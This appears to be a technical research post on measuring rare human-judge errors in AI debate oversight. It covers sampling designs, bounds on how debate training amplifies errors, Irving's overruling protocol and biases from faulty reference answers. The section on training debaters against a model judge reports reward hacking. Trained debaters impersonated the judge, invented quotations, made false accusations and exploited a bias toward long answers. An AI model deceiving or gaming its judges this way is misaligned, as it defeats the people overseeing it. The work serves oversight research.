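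Debate judges also work more slowly than people in search experiments, who make hundreds of decisions in a session. A judge who spends 15 minutes on each debate completes 32 in an eight-hour day. If 2% of debates were misleading, the judge would meet one about every day and a half, and would learn little from experience alone about how common they are. Instructions and payment rules may shape expectations more. Many debate judges also receive no feedback, and none is possible when nobody knows the correct answer. For judges without feedback, the experiments of Levari and colleagues may be a better guide than those on visual search, and a study with many misleading arguments could overstate how often judges miss them.

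The existence of some effect is therefore plausible, but its size and even its direction are unknown for debate.

### Designs that hide or vary the mix

The simplest remedy is to collect one judgment per person, as Liu and colleagues did in their detective debates. A judge who sees a single argument can't learn from earlier ones or adjust to how common hard cases are. But this measures the error rate of newcomers. If the judges in real oversight will read hundreds of debates in which almost nothing is wrong, they may become less attentive than newcomers, and the study would then understate how often they miss problems.

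A researcher can instead hide hard arguments in a long series of ordinary ones, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If 2% of the arguments are hard, each judgment of a hard one requires 49 judgments of ordinary ones. At $4.50 per judgment, that costs $225 in base pay for each hard argument, and a single judge would need over 12 hours to read all 50 debates.

The 49 ordinary judgments can serve as the uniform part of the sample if the researcher draws those arguments at random and has reference answers for them. In the two-group example, 3,000 judgments with 2% suspect arguments give a relative error of 44%, compared with 58% for uniform sampling and 31% for Neyman allocation. The design keeps part of the benefit of targeting, but that benefit almost disappears at the natural frequency of 1%.

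Evans and colleagues avoided most of this cost because the radiologists were going to read the ordinary mammograms anyway. A developer who already employs people to judge debates could do the same and pay only for the inserted arguments. The ordinary debates would make the mix realistic, but they usually couldn't be used to measure errors because they would have no reference answers. The researcher should wait until the end to reveal which arguments were inserted. In the hospital, radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on an inserted case learned at once that it was a test, which may have made them more alert.

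The third design measures the effect directly by assigning judges at random to different mixes and giving every group the same hard arguments. To detect a difference between error rates of 8% and 3% with 80% power, each group needs about 320 verdicts on hard arguments. It needs more if each person judges several, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar. A group whose mix is 50% hard arguments has to make 640 judgments to reach 320 hard verdicts, while a group with 2% has to make 16,000, which costs $72,000 in base pay.

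Even that experiment is better for detecting a shift than for correcting for one. If the groups err at exactly these rates, the ratio of their error rates has a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 5.5, which is too wide for a good correction factor. A rise in false alarms on ordinary arguments from 0.02% to 0.07% would offset the whole change in misses in the two-group example, and detecting it would take about 28,000 ordinary judgments in each group.

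A researcher could test judges with several proportions of hard cases, such as 50%, 20%, 5% and 2%, and extrapolate towards the natural rate. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold grew roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence. But Mitroff and Biggs's data show a low detection rate for items with a prevalence below 0.15%, which suggests that a linear extrapolation could underestimate misses where errors are rarest.

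The low-prevalence effect seems hard to train away, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one group tried seven changes to a search task, including slower responses and working in pairs. Detection improved only when the group added short periods in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

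A developer could also change the real task to match the study. If known misleading arguments made up 2% of what judges read, both during the study and afterwards, then e(x; q) would be the error probability in practice. Inserting these arguments may not improve the judges, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double reading. But it would keep the mix of cases the same in the study and in practice, and would require only about one extra judgment for every 49 ordinary ones.

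## Does a measured error rate hold once debaters are trained to win?

An error rate measured correctly on natural arguments can greatly understate the error rate in debates between trained debaters, because training rewards debaters for finding arguments on which the judge errs. The arguments that reach the judge after training form the induced distribution. How high the error rate could rise on this distribution depends on how much training changes the arguments and how well debaters can predict the judge.

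### A limit on how much training changes the arguments

Let p(x) be the probability of argument x before training and p′(x) its probability afterwards. Suppose that training never makes an argument more than K times as likely, and that judges respond to each argument as they did before. The error rate after training is then

Σ p′(x) · e(x) ≤ K · Σ p(x) · e(x) = Kε.

With K = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the error rate after training is at most 10%. It reaches 10% if 0.1% of arguments always fool the judge and training makes each of them 100 times as common. All other arguments would become only about 10% rarer, so most debates would look much as they did before.

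Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), has a built-in limit of this sort. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of what it would ordinarily do, rather than always taking the option that scores best. No option can therefore become more than 100 times as likely as it ordinarily would be.

Ordinary training puts no such limit on K, which can grow quickly in long texts for the same reason that importance weights do. A 2% change at every token of a 300-token argument is enough to raise Kε to 38%.

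Developers more often limit the average change in the probabilities of arguments, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Here D is the average of ln(p′(x)/p(x)) over the trained debater's arguments, where p(x) and p′(x) are the probabilities of argument x before and after training. Such a limit gives little protection against rare errors. If the error rate ε is 0.1% before training, D = 0.37 allows it to rise to 10%. D = 2.8, which is less than 0.01 per token for a 300-token argument, allows it to rise to 50%.

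### Picking the best of many candidates

The second calculation drops the limit K and asks what a debater could achieve by searching. Suppose the debater writes N independent candidates, each with probability ε of being an argument that fools the judge, and submits one that does if there is one. The error rate is then

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

For ε = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the formula gives 63%. The two calculations are consistent, because picking one of N candidates can make an argument at most N times as likely. At N = 100, the formula gives 9.5%, just under the limit Kε of 10%.

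The 63% figure depends on several assumptions:

- **The judge's errors are systematic.** If the judge instead slips with probability 0.1% on every argument, no candidate is better than another and the rate stays at 0.1%.
- **The debater can tell which candidates will work.** Suppose it recognises only half of the misleading arguments and mistakes 1% of the others for misleading ones. If it submits one of its suspects at random, the error rate is about 5%.
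- **Misleading arguments are equally common on every question.** If they all concern 1% of the questions, where they make up a tenth of the candidates, searching raises the error rate only to about 1%. A debater that can choose which sub-claims to dispute may be able to steer towards those questions, however.

An honest opponent could weaken the effect further by refuting the chosen argument. How much this helps depends on whether the dishonest debater can foresee the refutation. In the table, the dishonest debater can foresee it, so whenever it has a misleading argument that the opponent can't refute, it picks that one.

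| Candidates (N) | Opponent refutes no misleading arguments | Opponent can refute 90% | Opponent can refute 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

An opponent who can refute 90% of misleading arguments makes the dishonest debater search ten times as long for the same result. If the debater can't foresee which arguments the opponent will refute, the error rate stays below 10% however long it searches. These adjustments apply only if ε was measured on judges who read arguments without a reply. If those judges saw an equally able opponent's response, ε already includes its effect.

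Real opponents don't always help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, a second copy criticised its answers, and a weaker model judged them. With the critic, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often in three of five pairings of debater and judge, but there was no significant difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. An opponent also can't refute the obfuscated arguments described earlier, because it can't find the flaw.

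Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested the search itself on model judges. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the debater submitted whichever solution the judge rated highest in a smaller sample. On programming problems, selecting from up to 20 solutions made the debater win more often but give the right answer less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the critic search for its most persuasive critique made no detectable further difference. On visual puzzles, selection made the solutions more accurate even without a critic. The study covered only 28 selected problems.

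### Irving's overruling protocol

Irving's post for UK AISI proposes changing the rules of debate so that rare errors can't decide the outcome. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also chooses a classifier R, a rule that marks some questions as ones on which he may overrule the judge. Two rules apply:

1. **Rewrite.** If the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
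2. **Infrequent.** R may mark at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from the distribution μ.

If the judge is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of μ, Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the judge's answers, so Alice can't win with a false statement by exploiting the judge's errors. But Bob can also overrule correct answers to defeat a true statement. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of μ.

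Suppose μ is spread evenly over 100,000 questions and ε = 0.1%, so Bob may mark 100 of them. If Alice's claim depends on a majority of 99 published papers and 66 support it, Bob can overrule enough of the 66 to defeat her. But if the claim depends on a majority of 999 papers and 700 support it, Alice wins because she still has a majority after Bob overrules 100.

The result changes if μ covers only the 99 questions in the first example. Each question is then about 1% of the distribution, so Bob can't overrule any of them and Alice keeps her majority. But this requires a much stronger assumption about the judge, because a judge who is systematically wrong on even one of the 99 questions exceeds the permitted 0.1% error rate.

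This is the problem of choosing μ. With the natural distribution, researchers can measure ε before training, but everything relevant to a debate may be such a small part of μ that Bob can overrule it all. A commenter on Irving's post gives the analogy of a debate about whether a computer program halts. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can rewrite every one that Alice needs. With the induced distribution, Bob has less power to block true claims, but the judge has to be accurate on whatever trained debaters ask. Developers also can't measure ε on the natural distribution and use it to limit Bob on the induced one, because Alice could steer the debate towards the judge's errors more often than Bob is allowed to correct them.

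Real debaters have limited computing power, which causes two further difficulties. First, Bob can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. If people's errors follow no simple pattern, he may be unable to write a rule that picks them out. Irving expects some guarantee would still hold but isn't confident.

The second difficulty is that a full classifier would be too large for Bob to state during a debate. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. The developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asks Cliff whether to mark each question, resetting him every time so that he can't adapt his answers. The developer checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions by testing him on a random sample from μ. This requires no human judgments, so the sample can be very large. But Cliff has to know which of the judge's answers will need correcting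 before he has seen how the debate develops. Irving considers building Cliff up as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how to divide the permitted ε between branches that may ask the same questions.

### Other protocols that reject fragile arguments

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues also makes Alice lose if her argument is too fragile, but it measures fragility by the argument's structure (the sensitivity ρ) and doesn't need a distribution μ. An argument that fails if any of its 1,000 steps is false has ρ = 1,000, while the claim that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion has ρ of about 4.

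Li and colleagues prove that their protocol works on every question, whereas an earlier protocol worked only on average over a distribution. This would solve the problem of induced distributions if judges were always right, but the proof treats human answers as correct by definition. The protocol therefore addresses judge errors only indirectly, by excluding arguments that a few wrong answers could overturn.

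Their lower bound applies to any protocol that treats the human judge as a black box. If the debate has five levels and every step has a sensitivity of at least 4, a protocol that reaches the right conclusion 95% of the time needs at least 922 human answers, including any that an honest Bob obtains for himself. With ε = 0.1%, there is a 60% chance that at least one of these answers is wrong. Better rules alone can't avoid this risk by consulting people less.

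Chen and colleagues use robustness to remove the need for an opposing debater. In one of their protocols, a single AI proves its claim while the verifier spot-checks on the order of 1/ε human answers. This proof, too, requires the answers used for checking to be correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that it might be possible to convert arguments that aren't robust into stable ones that reach nearly the same conclusions.

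### Training debaters against a model judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained debaters against a judge with exploitable errors. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, a debater based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that favoured the debater. Averaging the verdicts reduces the effect of random errors, so the debaters mainly had systematic errors to exploit.

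When the debater, Alice, had no opponent, her reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's ability to recognise correct answers fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. If one untrained solution in 10,000 had contained them, a rise to 90% would imply a K of at least 9,000, far more than the 100 assumed above.

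Adding an opponent, Bob, who criticised each solution, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the correct answers. Her accuracy also did not collapse after the peak. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without reference answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

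But Bob could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured long responses. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this, and by late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers made the judge weaker, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge more reliable again, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

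The debaters' skill at convincing the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than their skill at mathematics, perhaps because the same tricks work on many questions. A human judge who fell for such tricks across many topics would be worse off than one whose errors all concerned a few topics. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by another group in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Carro and colleagues still list preventing such exploitation as an open challenge and cite work suggesting that diverse juries may help.

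Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge rather than people. They point out that the judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in different ways. The judge's errors were also common from the start, so the study can't show whether training debaters to win would expose errors that occur only once in a thousand arguments. The closest evidence with people is the earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that models trained on human approval became better at getting wrong answers accepted, though those models had no opponent.

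### Measuring the rate after training

A researcher can also measure the induced distribution directly, by pausing training, sampling debates from the current debaters and having people judge them. An increase in the error rate from 0.1% to 10% is easy to detect. At 10%, a random sample of 30 judgments has a 96% chance of containing at least one error, and costs $135 at the base pay used earlier. Showing that the rate is still below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free judgments, which cost $13,500, so repeating this at 20 points during training would cost $270,000.

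A measured error rate applies only to the debaters that produced the sample. If each further round of training can double the probability of an argument, the upper bound on the error rate grows eightfold after three rounds and 1,024-fold after ten, when it no longer rules anything out. Reweighting old verdicts cannot replace collecting new ones, because the largest weights would belong to arguments that the old debaters hardly ever wrote.

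If the debaters have changed only a little, old verdicts can reduce the number of new ones needed. Suppose an earlier study showed that ε is below 0.1%. Arguments that training has made at most twice as likely can then contribute no more than 0.2 percentage points to the new error rate, so people need to judge only the arguments whose probability has more than doubled. If these make up 5% of the new arguments and 300 judgments of them contain no errors, they contribute at most about 0.05 points. The total is then below about 0.25%, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two parts holds with 95% confidence. Uniform sampling would take 1,200 judgments to reach that bound. The method requires token probabilities from both versions of the debater, and judges whose behaviour hasn't changed. After a long period of training, most arguments may be more than twice as likely as before, and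 the researcher would have to start again.

All of these measurements need reference answers for the questions that trained debaters raise. A reply in the discussion under Irving's post suggests getting them from teams with more expertise and time. This would work only for questions that people can answer better with more effort.

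## Which biases remain, and how can a study limit them?

The estimates so far depend on the researcher being able to tell which verdicts are wrong. The researcher does this by comparing each verdict with a reference answer, but some reference answers are wrong too.

### Wrong reference answers

Suppose judges err on 0.1% of arguments, 0.5% of reference answers are wrong, and every question has two possible answers. Out of 100,000 arguments, judges get 100 wrong, and the reference answer is wrong for 500. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the verdict and the reference answer disagree about 600 times. The judge was right in five of every six of these cases. The apparent error rate is 0.6%, six times the true rate.

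Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a general formula for scoring mistakes, which they apply to attacks on AI systems. For a judge study it becomes

apparent rate = t · ε + u · (1 − ε),

where t is the chance of counting a real error as an error and u is the chance of counting a correct verdict as one. When ε is small, nearly all verdicts are correct, so even a tiny u matters. To keep this bias below a tenth of ε = 0.1%, the reference answers have to be right about 99.99% of the time.

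A researcher who knew t and u could solve the formula for ε. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of how medical researchers evaluate tests without a perfect standard, lists seven corrections that rely on knowing how accurate the standard is. But here the researcher would have to know u very precisely, because with an apparent rate of 0.6%, assuming u = 0.4% gives an ε of 0.2%, and assuming u = 0.6% gives zero.

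A search for errors also collects wrong reference answers, which makes the problem more visible. If the reference answer is wrong, most people will choose the other answer and appear to be wrong, so a surrogate that predicts people well will flag the argument. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of all original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main test had "misclassified", 61% of the labels that could be checked were wrong.

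Guo's formula for the share of flagged items with wrong labels is πc/s, where π is the share of all items with wrong labels, c is the share of those that the search flags, and s is the share of all items flagged. Suppose 0.5% of the 100,000 arguments have wrong reference answers, and a search flags 1% of the arguments, including 80% of those with wrong reference answers. Then 40% of the flagged arguments have wrong reference answers. If the search also finds 80 of 100 arguments that always mislead people, judges will appear to make 480 errors on the 1,000 flagged arguments, but 400 of these will be errors in the reference answers.

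Dismissing all apparent failures as the result of faulty reference answers would be just as wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up fifteen older tests for language models. Faulty questions or reference answers explained more than half of the models' apparent failures on most of these tests, but even the best models still made real mistakes on simple problems.

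### Rechecking by experts

An obvious remedy is to have experts re-examine the apparent failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit of a set of 500 programming problems, each of which three experts had already reviewed. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and another team checked every issue they raised. The audit found serious faults in the descriptions or scoring tests of 59.4% of the 138, so the original review had missed many.

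Most of those faults caused correct solutions to fail. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of 100 random problems from a related benchmark, where the most common fault was lenient tests that barely checked the required functionality. The two benchmarks differ, but an audit of failures is unlikely to find lenient tests on any benchmark, because lenient tests let incorrect solutions pass.

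In a judge study, experts who recheck only apparent failures can remove errors from the count but never add any. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so they describe their count of faulty questions as a lower bound. Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, advises against it in its statistical guidance. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, and says researchers must also check at least some of the agreements.

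How much this matters depends on whether judges and the people who wrote the reference answers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, they will hardly ever coincide. But suppose a common misconception gives the reference answer the same mistake as the judge in 50 of the 100 cases where the judge errs. Experts who recheck only disagreements will confirm the other 50 errors and report a rate of 0.05%, half the true value. The missed errors are among about 99,500 agreements, and finding even one of them reliably would take a random sample of about 6,000, as it would for the misleading arguments that a surrogate misses.

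The experts must also be extremely accurate. If they wrongly overturn one agreement in 1,000, they add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. It therefore makes sense to have a second panel confirm every reversal, and to hide the judge's verdict and the reference answer from both panels. Even careful people disagree, and the two ImageNet relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

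Some questions will turn out to be ambiguous. The FDA gives one option for handling unclear test results, which is to calculate everything twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. A researcher who finds three clear errors and three arguments that the experts can't settle could similarly report one set of results assuming three errors and another assuming six.

### Questions that nobody can settle

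A commenter on Irving's post for UK AISI objected that experiments can't verify ε, because many questions people would want to ask a judge have no known correct answers. Irving replied that more accurate answers from a team with more time and expertise would reveal something about ε, if researchers also know the distribution μ. He added that developers could also set ε based on how much progress it permits.

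Comparing judges with a better-resourced team measures how often they disagree with that team, which is an error rate only if the team is right. The FDA likewise notes that two medical tests can agree and both be wrong, and it recommends reporting "agreement" instead of accuracy when no reference standard exists. More effort won't settle every question, and some philosophical ones remain unsettled after centuries. If a researcher measured ε on questions that experts can settle and assumed it was the same elsewhere, the estimate would tend to be too low, because those questions are probably easier.

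Tuning ε by progress doesn't require correct answers because it doesn't measure the judge. It shows how many errors a protocol can allow for and still be useful. If that rate is 0.3% but judges err on 1% of questions, debate may still appear to make progress although its guarantee no longer holds. Irving concedes that this isn't a great option. Tuning could still give a measurement study a target, and a looser target would make the study much smaller.

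Neither reply fully answers the objection. For questions that even a well-resourced team can't settle, a low error rate remains an assumption.

### Stopping and reporting

A red team usually stops when it finds an error. Suppose a researcher tests random arguments, stops at the first error, and reports one error divided by the number of judgments. If the true error rate ε is 0.1%, this estimate averages 0.69%, about seven times the true rate, because a few studies find an error almost immediately and report a very high rate.

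The researcher can instead decide in advance to continue until judges have made r errors. According to *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010), Haldane first discussed this rule in 1945. If reaching r errors takes N judgments, the estimate (r − 1)/(N − 1) is unbiased for r of at least 2. For small ε, its relative error is about 1/√(r − 2), regardless of ε. Stopping at ten errors gives a relative error of 35% and takes about 10,000 judgments at ε = 0.1%. The researcher therefore knows the accuracy in advance, but not how many judgments the study will need. The confidence interval also has to match the stopping rule, and *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reviews suitable intervals.

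Reporting only successful attempts also exaggerates the error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two ways of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests, in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, and a method that works on 0.1% has a 32% chance. So if a red team misleads a judge on a third of its questions after 392 attempts at each, the judge may only be making random slips at a rate of 0.1% per attempt.

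Publishing only clean results makes the error rate look lower than it is. If the true error rate ε is 0.1%, a single study of 3,000 judgments has a 5% chance of finding no errors, but a developer who runs five such studies and publishes the best one has a 23% chance of publishing a clean result. Developers can prevent this by registering every study in advance and reporting all of them. Current practice is far from this standard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public reports on advanced AI models and found only one harm rate with exact figures for both failures and trials.

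A failed search is some evidence that judges are reliable, but less than the number of attempts suggests. Kaur points out that a red-teamer who tries 100 attacks, each adapted from the last, has run one trial, not 100. The weight of that trial depends on how often the same search would succeed against unreliable and reliable judges. If it would succeed 90% of the time against unreliable judges and 10% against reliable ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the judges are reliable by nine. If the figures are 90% and 85%, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The researcher would have to learn these figures by running the search on judges whose reliability is already known.

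### Judgments that aren't independent

The rule of three assumes independent judgments. But one person's verdicts tend to be similar, and so do different people's verdicts on the same argument. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments in each group (per person, or per argument) and ρ is the correlation between two judgments in the same group. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective number. The table shows what this does to a study of 3,000 judgments without an error, using illustrative correlations.

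| How the researcher collects 3,000 judgments | m | ρ | Design effect | Effective number | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people judge one different argument each | 1 | – | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300 people judge 10 different arguments each | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 120 people judge 25 different arguments each | 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 882 | 0.34% |
| 10 people judge each of 300 arguments, and all errors are systematic | 10 | 1 | 10 | 300 | 1.0% |

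The last case is the most misleading. If an argument fools either every judge or none, nine of its ten verdicts add no information, so collecting more verdicts on the same arguments can't replace testing new ones.

Kaur warns that putting the effective number into a formula for independent trials is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the error probability varies from group to group. For the 300 people, this model gives a bound of 0.14% instead of 0.19%. Both methods need a value for ρ, which researchers can't estimate from a study in which no judge made an error. They would have to estimate it from verdicts on harder arguments or assume a cautious value.

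A study also has to make clear what it counts. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts, or 1.2%. Readers can't calculate the rate per response because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Similarly, if a study reported only the number of arguments that misled at least one of ten judges, readers couldn't calculate how often individual judges were misled.

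### A complete study with 6,000 judgments

A design that combines these precautions has 6,000 people judge one argument each. This avoids clustering by judge and keeps judges from adapting to the mix of arguments, but the result then applies to people who are new to the task.

1. The researcher uses a red team and a surrogate judge to look for misleading arguments on one set of questions. From what they find, the researcher builds a rule for marking suspect arguments. None of these verdicts count towards the estimate.
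2. Debaters write 500,000 arguments from the target distribution on other questions. The rule marks 1% of them as suspect.
3. Before anyone judges these arguments, the researcher publishes the rule, the sample sizes, the weights and the plan for rechecking, so that the results can't influence any of them.
4. People judge 3,000 arguments drawn at random from the whole pool (the uniform part) and 3,000 drawn at random from the suspect arguments (the targeted part).
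5. Experts who don't know the verdicts recheck the reference answers for the whole uniform part. In the targeted part, they recheck every disagreement and a random fifth of the agreements. A second panel confirms any reversal.

Suppose, as in the earlier two-group example, that judges err on 8% of suspect arguments and 0.02% of the rest, so ε is about 0.1%. A plausible outcome would be:

| | Uniform part | Targeted part |
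|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Verdicts that differ from the reference answer | 17 | 350 |
| Of these, wrong reference answers | 15 | 117 |
| Of these, judge errors | 2 | 233 |
| Agreements that experts recheck | 2,983 | 530 of 2,650 |
| Shared mistakes they find | 1 | 1, which counts as 5 |
| Total judge errors | 3 | 238 |

Two of the three errors in the uniform part were on suspect arguments. The third was on an unsuspected argument, where the reference answer was wrong in the same way as the judge's answer.

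The two parts together form a defensive mixture with λ = 50%. An unsuspected argument has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and a suspect one has a weight of 1/(0.5 + 0.5 · 100) = 0.0198. With 240 errors on suspect arguments and one on the rest, the estimate is

ε̂ = (0.0198 · 240 + 2 · 1)/6,000 = 0.11%.

The upper bound uses only the uniform part. Three errors in 3,000 independent judgments give a 95% bound of 0.26%, which doesn't depend on the rule for marking suspects. Both figures depend heavily on the rechecking:

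| Treatment of reference answers | Weighted estimate | 95% upper bound from the uniform part |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher accepts them all | 0.58% | 0.85% |
| Experts recheck only disagreements | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Experts recheck agreements too | 0.11% | 0.26% |

The estimate is still imprecise. Nearly a third of it comes from the single error on an unsuspected argument, and 55% of such studies would find no error among those arguments. One error in 2,970 judgments is compatible with an error rate from about 0.001% to 0.19%. Adding the 0.08 percentage points from suspect arguments, which the study measures well, gives a range for ε of roughly 0.08% to 0.27%.

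On average, this design has a relative error of 26%, compared with 41% for 6,000 uniform judgments, but it gives a looser bound. A fully uniform study would typically find six errors and give a bound of 0.20%. Neither study could show that ε is below 0.1%, but the mixed design's bound would be low enough for a protocol that tolerates 0.3%. The researcher should choose which bound to report before seeing the data, because picking the lower one afterwards would be another form of selective reporting.

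The judges would cost $27,000 in base pay, but the experts may cost more because they have to recheck 3,880 arguments. If two experts check each argument for half an hour apiece, the experts will spend 3,880 hours in total, compared with 1,500 for the judges.

### Biases and their remedies

The table covers biases in the estimated error rate and two problems that only make the confidence interval too narrow. The direction of a bias can depend on the method, as it did in Parulekar and Liu's tests on small language models.

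| Source of bias | Effect on the estimate | How to detect it | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling hard arguments | Too high | Check the sampling plan | Reweighting |
| Undercoverage | Usually too low, occasionally far too high | Compare with a uniform sample big enough to contain errors | Design, in part: a defensive mixture |
| A search that finds no errors | Zero | Count the errors | Design: a uniform sample, to get a bound |
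| Extrapolating from more common errors | Either direction | Compare with direct counts where errors are common enough | Nothing reliable |
| Overconfident difficulty scores | Too low if a stratum gets no judgments, otherwise noisier | Compare scores with observed errors | Design: a minimum sample from each stratum |
| Reusing pilot judgments | Too low | Recalculate without the pilot | Design: leave the pilot out |
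| Surrogate blind spots, or errors without earlier doubt | Too low | Judge a sample of the arguments that the search passed over | Design: include that sample in the estimate |
| Discarding arguments that fail a screen | Too high | Count the discarded arguments | Reweighting, plus a sample of the discarded arguments |
| Red-team arguments of unknown probability | Too high | Look for a record of how each argument was selected | Nothing |
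| Judges who adapt to the mix of arguments | Misses often too low, total error in either direction | Assign judges to different mixes at random | Design: one argument per person, or a realistic mix |
| Judges unlike those in real use | Either direction | Give both groups the same arguments | Design: recruit similar judges |
| Arguments without an opponent's reply | Probably too high | Test the same arguments with replies | Design: show judges whole debates |
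| Further training of the debaters | Too low | Have people judge new debates | Design: repeat the measurement |
| Wrong reference answers | Usually too high | Recheck disagreements | Design: better reference answers |
| Rechecking only disagreements | Too low | Recheck a random sample of agreements | Design, with reweighting of that sample |
| Mistakes that judges share with the experts | Too low | No known test | Nothing |
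| Leaving out questions that experts can't settle | Probably too low | No known test | Nothing |
| Stopping at the first error | Too high | Check the stopping rule | Design: fix the number of judgments or errors |
| Selective reporting | Too high if only successful searches appear, too low if only clean studies do | Compare reports with registered plans | Design: register and report every study |
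| Clustered judgments | Unbiased, but the interval is too narrow | Estimate ρ from repeated judgments | Design: fewer judgments per person and per argument |
| No observed errors in a stratum | Unbiased on average, but the interval is too narrow | Count errors by stratum | Design: exact limits for each stratum |
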